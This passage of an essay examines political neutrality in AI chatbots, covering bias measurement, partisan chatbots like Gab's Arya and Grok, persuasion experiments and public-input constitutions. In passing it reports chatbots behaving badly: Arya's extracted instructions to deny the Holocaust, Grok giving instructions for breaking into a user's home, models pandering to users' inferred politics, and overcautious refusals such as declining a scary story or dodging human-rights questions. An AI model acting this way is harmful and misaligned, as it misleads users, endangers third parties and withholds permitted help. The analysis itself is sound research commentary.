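*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* replies that seeking equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, but this helps only after someone has recognized the group as a side. Still, the status quo doesn't always suit the same party, since an answer that made change look risky would help Democrats in a debate about cutting Social Security and Republicans in a debate about gun control. The objection is therefore strongest for people whose views neither party represents.

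The next premise is that nobody can verify neutrality, because a developer's intentions are hidden and an answer's effects are uncertain, but researchers can measure some effects. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment in which talking with language models made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. The shift alone doesn't show that the models were slanted, since good arguments can also change minds. Stray points out that a model trained never to change anyone's vote might hide important information or even lie.

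Paired-prompt tests compare what a chatbot writes for each side, so testers don't have to guess at intentions or effects. These tests measure only one sense of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) credits the philosopher John Rawls with the argument that neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects can't all be achieved at once. People who want a shared standard therefore have to agree on which of these they mean.

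The remaining premise is technical. Training data and human raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer by chance. These problems rule out a guarantee that every answer will be neutral, but they don't rule out making models more neutral. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

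Their argument succeeds against perfect neutrality, which few voters would demand, but it is much weaker against the idea that both parties could accept a chatbot as fair enough.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations, each with its own costs.

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds information people may need |
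| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related information instead | Can confuse people or hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Can create false balance |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labeling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still persuade |
| One chatbot | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | Consistent answers can all be slanted |
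| One chatbot | Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own politics | Can reinforce the user's biases |
| One chatbot | System transparency | Publishing the chatbot's known leanings | Reveals slant without removing it |
| All chatbots | Neutrality through diversity | Offering chatbots with different leanings | Some may spread misinformation |

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what most people mean by a balanced answer, but whether an answer meets that standard depends on which views count as reasonable. Rawls, who coined the phrase, deliberately left "reasonable" vague, but a developer can't, because its chatbot has to include or exclude particular claims.

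A test by Fisher and colleagues shows how a model can overuse balance. They wrote questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that these did not call for balanced answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the answers, and its labels matched human judgments only 75 percent of the time in a small check.

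Claude's caution resembles Gemini's answer about Hitler, since both models treated widely shared values as open questions. But the researchers had to decide which values were shared widely enough to be stated without an opposing view, and a critic could dispute some of their choices.

### Who decides what is settled

Hall proposes that chatbots state facts plainly when the evidence is overwhelming and present the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or values compete. If asked about tax cuts, a chatbot could tell every user that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, then give the best arguments for and against cutting taxes anyway. A Republican who believed otherwise would be corrected on that point but could still find a good case for his policy in the answer.

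A chatbot can try to be both neutral and accurate by stating facts as facts and presenting opinions as opinions. This works well when people agree about which parts of a question are factual, but they often don't. Trump's order treats systemic racism as an ideological concept, while many Democrats think researchers have documented it. Many conservatives consider it a plain fact that a person's sex can't change, while many liberals think the dispute is partly about what words such as "woman" should mean. Each side would want the chatbot to state its own view as fact and present the other's as opinion.

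Written rules don't remove the difficulty. Fisher and colleagues drew up a flowchart for choosing among refusal, balance and the other techniques. It easily handles "Where can I vote?", but they admit that whether humans cause climate change is a harder question, because people can interpret the flowchart's questions differently. Hall concedes that deciding when evidence is settled is "enormously difficult". He recommends that companies document how they decide, which would at least let critics dispute a stated rule.

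Accurate facts alone don't make an answer neutral either. An answer about immigration could be true in every sentence but mention only the crimes immigrants have committed, or only the taxes they pay. Stray identifies omission, selective examples and misleading framing as ways to deceive people with facts.

He proposes letting people on each side check the answer. Developers would look for the answer with "maximum equal approval". They would first discard any answer if another one pleased one side more without pleasing the other less, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The table below applies this rule to three possible answers about whether tax cuts pay for themselves, with invented approval scores from 0 to 1.

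| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain no | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| "Experts are divided" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| No, followed by the best case for tax cuts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If developers tested only the first two answers, they would choose the false one, "Experts are divided", because its gap is much smaller. If they also tested the third, they would choose that instead, because both parties prefer it to the false answer and its gap is smaller than the plain no's. Whether selecting for equal approval favors accurate answers would then depend on whether someone can write an accurate answer that both parties prefer to a vague one.

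*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* predicts that the method will encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. This is plausible when each side can recognize the other's errors, but less so when a false belief is popular in one party and the other side doesn't know the subject well enough to object. The paper limits its experiment to 20 policy issues that depend on values and leaves factual disputes to future work, so the prediction remains untested.

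### Whether accurate answers look slanted

The closest evidence comes from the control group in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. After ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, Republicans in this group were more likely than Democrats to see it as biased against them. They may have been reacting to its corrections, but they may also have suspected it of bias beforehand. Most of the group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so an accurate correction doesn't automatically seem biased.

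People can also notice a political leaning and still learn from the answer. Most participants in the fact-checking experiments by He and colleagues correctly recognized which way each chatbot leaned, and the fact-checks still generally helped them. Because these chatbots had political personas, the result can't show whether people see accuracy by itself as slanted. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate in both experiments, partly because of the websites it could search. A developer that drew equally from each side's sources might lose some accuracy.

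Wording may explain some of the slant that people see in accurate answers. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had conservatives rate opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Each headline appeared at random in its original wording or in a version where a language model had replaced emotional and moralizing words but kept the factual content. Overall, the study concluded that AI rewriting can make people more receptive to news from the other side, although language models overestimated how well it would work. Opinion headlines differ greatly from a chatbot's answer about tax revenue, but the same approach could help a developer keep an unwelcome fact while removing needless provocation.

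No published experiment appears to have asked Republicans and Democrats to rate the slant of chatbot answers whose accuracy was known, including answers that stated facts awkward for each party. If calmer wording removed most of the perceived slant in such an experiment, developers could satisfy both parties without giving up accuracy. If people still saw slant whenever a fact hurt their own side, developers would have to choose between stating the fact and winning equal approval from both parties.

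## Whether each side should have its own chatbot

One argument for giving each party its own chatbot is that developers would no longer have to choose between stating an awkward fact and winning equal approval from both parties. Republicans and Democrats already watch different news channels, and they could use different chatbots too. Each user would pick a model with an openly stated political leaning, or a neutral one, and switch if she disliked its answers. On this view, the country doesn't need a shared standard for political answers.

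### The case for open leanings

Andrew Torba, who runs the far-right social network Gab, wrote in a post quoted by Downes.ca that "every AI chatbot carries the bias of its creators," a premise many academics accept. If full neutrality is impossible, a company that advertises its chatbot's leaning is more honest than one that claims its chatbot has none, and its users can allow for the leaning when they read an answer.

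Choice could also lower the political stakes of each company's decisions. As long as most people use one of a few chatbots, a small change to a default answer can reach millions of voters, so both parties have good reason to fight over it. If people used a dozen chatbots with different politics, a conservative who disliked ChatGPT's answer on abortion could switch to another chatbot, and OpenAI's decisions would matter less to everyone else.

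With separate chatbots, nobody would have to pick political values for the whole country either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to government doing so, and describes Trump's order on "woke AI" as an attempt to "strong-arm AI companies" into following his administration's ideology. Someone who shares that objection and is equally unwilling to let OpenAI's staff decide may prefer no common rule.

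America's openly partisan newspapers are the usual precedent for giving each side its own chatbot. *AI's Political Architecture* quotes the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who wrote that early newspapers "were little more than public relations tools funded by politicians". People who bought a party's paper generally knew its slant. The Fairness Doctrine later required broadcasters to air contrasting views, partly because frequencies were scarce, and regulators repealed it partly because Americans had gained so many other sources of news. Chatbots don't need frequencies, but He and colleagues point out that only a few companies have the resources to build and run large language models, so the supply is still limited.

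The later history of newspapers gives less support to the case for partisan chatbots. As printing got cheaper and journalism became a profession, newspapers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology. Chatbot companies might do the same, since a neutral product can attract customers from both parties. Defenders of choice could welcome that, but it would make partisan chatbots a stage in the market rather than a lasting substitute for a shared standard.

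### What Gab and xAI offer

Gab's Arya is the clearest example of a chatbot with an open leaning. In January 2023 Torba called for a "based" AI (slang for unapologetic about one's views) with no hate-speech filters. Daily Dot's *'Based AI'* reports that Gab's first product was an image generator called Gabby. Early in 2024 the company launched a platform that soon had 91 chatbot characters, including versions of Hitler and Trump, with Arya as the default.

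Arya's instructions went well beyond conservative values. Gilbert reports in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that when Arya was given prompts designed to reveal its instructions, the ones it listed included believing that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and being against vaccines. A conservative parent might reasonably want a chatbot that shares her religious outlook, but this one also came with false history. Wanting a chatbot that shares your values isn't a reason to want one that is wrong about the past.

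An advertised leaning can also be inaccurate. Gab says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", according to The Decoder, yet Arya leaned left in Schaul's test for the *Washington Post*. In a promotional email, Torba had told Gab's users that Arya was the only model to land consistently in the "right-wing quadrant" of a political quiz. The email appears in an article by the Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism. Both results could be genuine, because quizzes and open questions test different things, but many of Arya's answers would have surprised a customer who relied on the email.

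Gab may have responded to the *Post*'s result. deepd1ve's *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, a blog post that favors Arya, reports that Gab promoted a "right-wing" AI by running the *Post*'s published test on it. This is weak evidence about the model, but it suggests that in a market for partisan chatbots, outsiders might measure each chatbot's leaning and companies might compete to have the leaning they advertised.

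Grok fits the case for chatbots with open political leanings less well, because Musk has promoted it as "truth-seeking" and vowed to make it politically neutral, rather than selling it as the Republican chatbot. His admirers often want neutrality too. One conservative critic told Fox News that Grok offered "a rare flash of transparency" by showing its sources, and added that AI should be a neutral tool. People who think this way believe other chatbots get answers wrong, and they want an accurate one rather than one for each side.

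A person who chooses Grok also can't be sure its politics will stay the same. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had changed Grok's system prompt to instruct it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Users noticed a shift to the right. Grok's reply to one user said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Someone who had picked Grok for its politics in May would have had a different product by July, and could respond by switching only if they noticed the change.

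A duty to disclose a chatbot's aims could help. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said that AI companies could be breaking the federal law it enforces against deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. An openly conservative or progressive chatbot could probably meet that condition more easily than one whose developer promised objectivity while secretly tuning it to help a party.

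EFF and two other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, which they consider an unconstitutional attempt to regulate lawful speech. Their objection is also a problem for the case for choice, because the commission would have to decide which answers a company had distorted and which were accurate in order to enforce the policy. Choice was supposed to make that kind of government judgment unnecessary.

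### Which chatbot people pick

In the second of two fact-checking experiments by He and colleagues, 293 American adults each chose either a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot and used it to check all eight headlines. Most picked the one closer to their own politics. In the first experiment, every participant used both chatbots.

As in the first experiment, the menu identified the chatbots by examples of the outlets they would search, not by ideology. The examples included *The Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones* for the left-leaning chatbot, and Breitbart, Fox News and Newsmax for the right-leaning one.

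| Participants | Chose the left-leaning chatbot | Chose the right-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Conservatives were much less likely than liberals to choose the chatbot that matched their politics. Roughly 38 of the about 106 conservatives chose the one that searched outlets such as MSNBC. The outlets' reputations may explain this better than ideology does. Some moderates and conservatives may have considered *The Guardian* more reliable than Breitbart for checking facts, whatever they thought of its politics. A right-leaning list headed by the *Wall Street Journal* might have attracted more of them.

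The choices also didn't include a neutral chatbot, so the result can't show that anyone prefers a slanted chatbot to a neutral one. A third chatbot that searched only the Associated Press and Reuters might have drawn users from both of the others.

This is one reason the result is compatible with the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which members of both parties gave their highest ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Another is that those respondents judged anonymous text, while these participants chose a source before reading any answer. A liberal who thinks of *The Guardian* as ordinary news and Breitbart as propaganda would pick the left-leaning chatbot because she wanted an unslanted answer, and a conservative could pick the right-leaning one for the same reason. Partisan chatbots could therefore attract many users even if hardly anyone wanted partisan answers.

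Behavior on X offers a more realistic comparison. He and colleagues cite preliminary research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who found that Republican users of X tended to ask Grok for fact-checks rather than Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot also available there. But some of these users may have chosen Grok because they knew it better, or trusted it more because it belongs to the same company as X.

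Picking a congenial chatbot reduced accuracy for some users. Across the two experiments, the left-leaning chatbot correctly labeled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. When judging true headlines, users followed their chosen chatbot's mistakes almost as readily as its correct answers. Their trust in a true headline rose by an average of 1.09 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot called it true, and fell by 1.02 points when the chatbot called it false. Mistakes about false headlines had a smaller effect, raising trust by only 0.27 points, while correct verdicts lowered it by 0.85.

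The researchers also told both chatbots to consult independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. A commercial partisan chatbot would not have to do this, so its users might see more errors.

Letting people choose their chatbot may also have created a small gap in trust between liberals and conservatives. Before the fact-checks, the two groups trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After correct fact-checks from the chatbots they had chosen, conservatives trusted those headlines less than liberals did. No such gap appeared when everyone used both chatbots. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites like Snopes may explain part of the gap.

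### Personalization without a choice

People can also end up with a chatbot that leans their way without choosing one. ChatGPT's memory feature lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations, which may contain hints about her politics. The Princeton audit before the 2026 midterms tested whether drawing on those conversations changes what ChatGPT tells people about an election.

Princeton CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to send questions such as where the candidates stood on corruption or how tariffs had affected the country. It sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3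 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on that seven-point scale. Compared with answers given without memory, ratings moved at least one point toward the user's party in 19 percent of cases and at least that far the other way in 14 percent. The average shift was 0.11 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, though the Republican figure could be due to chance.

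The chatbot very rarely gave explicit advice. Only 2 of the 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial change in the chatbot's tone or in the political leaning of its sources, and they think the difference came from what the answers emphasized. For instance, turning memory on reduced the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first from 56 to 48 percent.

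This effect is small, and few voters would notice it in a single conversation. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that their numbers may change as they refine the method. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team studying chatbots' answers about elections thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

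Another study suggests the effect might be larger when a conversation itself reveals the user's politics. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that hadn't been peer-reviewed, had AI-run characters with different politics talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The characters never stated their ideology, but both chatbots adapted to it. An invented character may reveal its politics more plainly than a real person, so the result is hard to compare with Princeton's.

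This kind of personalization lacks the appeal of letting users choose, because the user hasn't picked a leaning or been told about one. It is also much harder to defend on vaccine safety than on immigration policy, where people can want different laws, because a vaccine's risks don't depend on how a patient votes.

### How slanted models move people

The chatbot a person chooses can also change her politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They didn't tell participants that the model might be biased.

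In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after discussing them with the model. One topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The researchers picked unfamiliar subjects partly because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Democrats who used the conservative model became more supportive of conservative positions than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal model became less supportive of those positions.

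In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose model came from the other side.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
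|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last were statistically clear. They show that a partisan chatbot can bring someone closer to the other party, but few people would pick such a chatbot if they could choose their own. The results for people whose model shared their politics are therefore more relevant. In the budget task, these people also moved further in their own party's direction than people with the neutral model did. If Democrats mostly used liberal chatbots and Republicans mostly used conservative ones, the two groups could move further apart.

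Defenders of choice would answer that an openly partisan chatbot, unlike these models, warns its users. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT might favor the other party, its persuasive effect fell by about a quarter. But that warning was about a chatbot favoring the opposing side, and one advertised as being on the user's side may be more persuasive as a result. Fisher and colleagues also found that the 54 percent of participants who recognized their model's bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. That comparison wasn't randomized and the groups were small, so it could have missed a modest benefit from recognizing the bias.

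The experiment measured only immediate effects, and the researchers had told the models to take a side, so drift between the parties is a risk rather than an established result. Later, much larger experiments confirm that chatbots can change political opinions, and they also raise a concern about accuracy. Scientific American quotes the researcher David Rand, who said that models arguing for right-leaning candidates "made way more inaccurate claims". The pattern held across countries and models. Users of rival partisan chatbots might therefore get answers that differ in reliability as well as in politics.

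### People who didn't choose the model

Despite these drawbacks, adults are entitled to choose their own sources of political argument. One chatbot could begin its answer about school vouchers with parents' freedom to choose a school, and another with the money that public schools might lose. Fisher and colleagues' models differed in this way, using similar persuasive techniques but emphasizing different themes, such as security or fairness. Emphasis can change minds, but so can a newspaper editorial. A Democrat can tolerate her neighbor's conservative chatbot without approving of its answers.

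Her tolerance is less relevant when the chatbot's conduct affects her directly. In July 2025 Grok gave instructions for breaking into a particular X user's home. Letting other people choose Grok didn't mean that he had agreed to its rules, and switching to ChatGPT would not have helped him. Gab's chatbot has also posted inflammatory and antisemitic replies on X, where people who would never open Gab could see them.

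A chatbot's answers can reach people who didn't ask for them, even when the chatbot doesn't post in public. DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa*, a Romanian news report, describes research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information sources. NewsGuard found American influencers sharing screenshots from a chatbot called Uncensored AI to make conspiracy theories look credible. The chatbot had claimed, among other things, that Democrats rigged the 2020 election. Three of the influencers had a combined 3.4 million followers on X, most of whom probably hadn't chosen to use the chatbot themselves.

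Reference works spread a model's leaning less noticeably. Grok, xAI's model, writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that presents itself as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if it had a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of the Democrats. The comparison can't show which encyclopedia is fairer, since Wikipedia may have its own slant. People and other AI systems consult these pages, so someone could absorb Grok's view of a senator from a chatbot they chose for its neutrality.

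User choice is least helpful when a public agency picks the model. GSA offered Grok to every federal agency, and citizens who deal with an agency have no say in whether it accepts the offer. An agency could let people choose between a conservative assistant and a liberal one, but that would make little sense for most of its work. A taxpayer who asks which deductions she can claim needs the legally correct answer, which should be the same from either assistant.

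## What people in both parties accept as rules for chatbots

Public agencies, and companies that want customers from both parties, have to serve Republicans and Democrats with the same chatbot, so its rules need support on both sides. Polls have found a good deal of agreement between the parties about AI, but most of it concerns what government should do or how people feel about chatbots, and very little concerns what a chatbot may write.

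### What the polls asked

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the federal government to keep AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

People can mean many things by human control. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*. A Republican and a Democrat could both fear an AI that escapes its operators and still disagree about how ChatGPT should answer a question on abortion. The parties were further apart on the pace of AI development. About three-quarters of Democrats called it too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

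Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it. But conservatives who gave that answer may want a law against "woke AI", while liberals may want one against discriminatory algorithms.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll described in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, but only 28 percent chose the technology industry itself to oversee it. Doubts about the industry have also become more partisan. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies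 to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties hadn't differed meaningfully.

In March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 adults how comfortable they would feel letting a chatbot help them pick a candidate in the midterms. Fifty-nine percent of Republicans were uncomfortable, compared with 63 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of independents. The difference between Republicans and Democrats is small enough that it could be due to chance.

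The question was about respondents' own behavior, so the answers don't show whether they support a rule against voting advice. Someone who would never ask ChatGPT whom to vote for may still want it to answer other people who ask. To measure support for a rule, a pollster would have to ask whether chatbots should refuse to give anyone voting advice.

The second poll asked voters whether they trust AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. According to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57 percent trusted it not very much or not at all, while 39 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats trusted it. (The article describes these people as trusting AI "a great deal", but figures this high probably include people with only some trust.) The parties' answers were similar, but each respondent could decide what "unbiased" meant. A Republican who thinks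 chatbots are too liberal and a Democrat who thinks they are too timid about Trump would both count as distrustful.

None of these pollsters asked people in both parties to accept or reject a particular rule for political answers. Two AI companies have come closer by asking members of the public to help write their rules.

### The public constitution of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology, invited Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The result was a constitution, meaning a written list of principles that a developer uses in training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

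The organizers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the country's population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI, because people who weren't had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in a pilot. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and impossible requests, 275 statements remained.

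Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then selected statements by what they call group-aware consensus, rather than by overall popularity. They calculated it by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other that agreed. The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agreed and 0 if nobody in at least one group did.

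Suppose 600 people in group A and 400 in group B all vote on four statements. The percentages are invented.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should tell the truth | 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.86 |
| The AI should put marginalized communities first | 95% | 40% | 73% | 0.38 |
| The AI should be friendly | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Developers shouldn't train AI on DEI principles | 10% | 85% | 40% | 0.09 |

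A simple majority vote would adopt the first three statements. Scoring by group prevents the larger group from imposing a rule on the smaller one. It ranks the second statement far down the list because most of group B doesn't support it, even though 73 percent of all participants do.

The third statement also falls short of the 0.723 cutoff that Huang and colleagues used. To reach that score, a statement needed the support of about 85 percent of each group, or of nearly everyone in one group and almost three-quarters of the other. This is stricter than a shared standard requires, since 80 percent of both groups is plainly most people. The researchers arrived at this cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that they could compare the two.

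The scores were also imprecise. Each participant voted on only about 34 statements, so the average statement got at most about 140 votes, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. With 50 votes, a result of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Some statements near the cutoff probably passed or failed by chance.

### What participants agreed on

The researchers combined similar statements among those that passed, which left 75 principles. Many are about truthfulness, such as preferring the answer "most grounded in facts". Others call for answers that are fair and impartial, reflect all sides of a situation, or don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty. About half the ideas also appear in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

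Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives two examples of more political statements that were excluded because the groups disagreed. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

The organizers' starting statements also included calls to prioritize marginalized communities, to rectify historical injustices, and to protect free speech even when content might be harmful. None of the three appears in the final list, presumably because they scored too low. The method seems to have removed both progressive-sounding and conservative-sounding proposals, leaving rules that few people campaign against.

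Anthropic says a statement that AI shouldn't be trained on the principles of DEI failed for a different reason, which was low overall agreement. Trump later singled out DEI in his order on "woke AI". The result doesn't show that participants wanted DEI in AI, since passing on the statement also lowered its score. It also doesn't show how Republicans voted.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. That is only partly right, since a group much smaller than half could block a statement. But a rule that mattered a great deal to 40 percent of participants and to nobody else had no chance of being adopted, so a conservative who strongly wanted the statement about DEI could reasonably say that the process offered him only a veto.

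### Whether the groups stand in for parties

Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". Their evidence is that people mostly agreed with each other. On the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points. But the study's two opinion groups were clusters of people who had voted alike, not Republicans and Democrats, and for privacy reasons the researchers didn't break down the votes by demographic group.

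We can partly fill the gap by calculating the lowest possible support among Republicans. Suppose 40 percent of the participants were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 85 percent of all participants agreed with a statement. Even if the 15 percent who didn't agree all came from that Republican group, 62.5 percent of the group (25 out of 40) would still have agreed. So the principles that passed probably had majority support in both parties, if we count people who lean toward a party as members. If a narrower definition made Republicans a quarter of the sample, the same calculation would guarantee support from only 40 percent of them.

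This is fairly good evidence that Republicans and Democrats who knew something about AI in 2023 accepted the same general principles, but not that they would have applied them in the same way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it.

### What the rules did to the model

The researchers trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. During training, a grader model repeatedly chose which of two answers better fit a principle. The version with the public's constitution did about as well as the other on tests of knowledge and mathematics and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

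The public's model often answered factual questions more directly. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained that the landing was real, while the other model said it had no view on such controversial claims. But the public's model declined to answer political survey questions more often. Huang and colleagues think both differences came from the emphasis on objectivity, which led the model to follow the scientific consensus on matters of fact and decline to answer on matters of opinion.

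The answer on climate change from the public's model was less clear. It began with a disclaimer that the model doesn't make judgments about whether climate change is real, then stated that scientists overwhelmingly consider it real and human-caused, and ended by leaving the truth to "human scientists and citizens". One of the public's principles favors facts over opinion, and another favors acknowledging more than one correct answer. A reader could cite the first in support of the statement about scientists and the second in support of the ending. The researchers hadn't asked participants which principle should take priority, and they left such conflicts to the model.

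Another popular rule was that the AI should be as unscary as possible. When a tester asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused to write one. Few voters can have intended this, and they may have been thinking of threats or menacing robots. They had no example answers to show them how a model might apply the rule.

Training the model on the public's rules about impartiality didn't remove its political leaning either. The researchers compared both models' answers to survey questions with those of American respondents. According to Anthropic, both models' answers were closer to those of self-described liberals than to those of conservatives, by a small but statistically significant amount.

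Anthropic did not permanently adopt the public's version, and it later published a new constitution for Claude that it described as the company's own vision for the chatbot's values and behavior.

### OpenAI's rankings of answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged answers instead of rules. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests where people might reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should behave.

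Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. Three of the answers represented different opinions about the best way to respond, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. OpenAI then had a newer model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its chatbots.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They agreed especially often on requests involving honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

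The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers that people and the model ranked in the same order, random guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI also concedes that the model had learned from data about human preferences, so it may have ranked the answers as people tend to, regardless of the written rules.

The exercise is even weaker evidence about the parties. It included only about 330 Americans, and OpenAI reports their age, gender, race, education and use of AI but no results by party. The company looked for preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for future research. Republicans and Democrats could still disagree about a rule that most Kenyan, Dutch and American participants liked.

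OpenAI turned the rankings into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Employees then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI says it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or for practical reasons. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

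The changes OpenAI adopted affected the Model Spec's guidance on political content, but the company did not adopt participants' proposals on tailored political content and erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). One of its general concerns was that permissive rules might allow mass manipulation. That concern is reasonable, and participants who judged one answer at a time had little reason to think about it. But the episode also shows that the public had only an advisory role in OpenAI's decision.

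Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not train a model to measure the effect of the public's changes. The immediate result of its 2025 exercise was new text in the Model Spec. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such exercises. The 2025 exercise also raised the possibility of several defaults for people with different values, which would mean giving up one shared standard for at least some questions.

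*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes a method for combining rules and cases. It draws general principles from people's statements of their values and narrower ones from the reasons people give for preferring one answer to another. For example, a person who prefers an answer about rent control because it mentions tenants gives the developer a more specific instruction than "be fair". The method scores the narrower principles by how well they predict people's choices.

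It scores the general statements by how close they are in meaning to the other statements people submitted, as a rough substitute for consensus. That could mislead a developer in a divided country. If most of the statements came from Democrats, the most typical statement might be one that Republicans reject. Measuring support separately in each party would reveal this.

### When people agree that a claim is false

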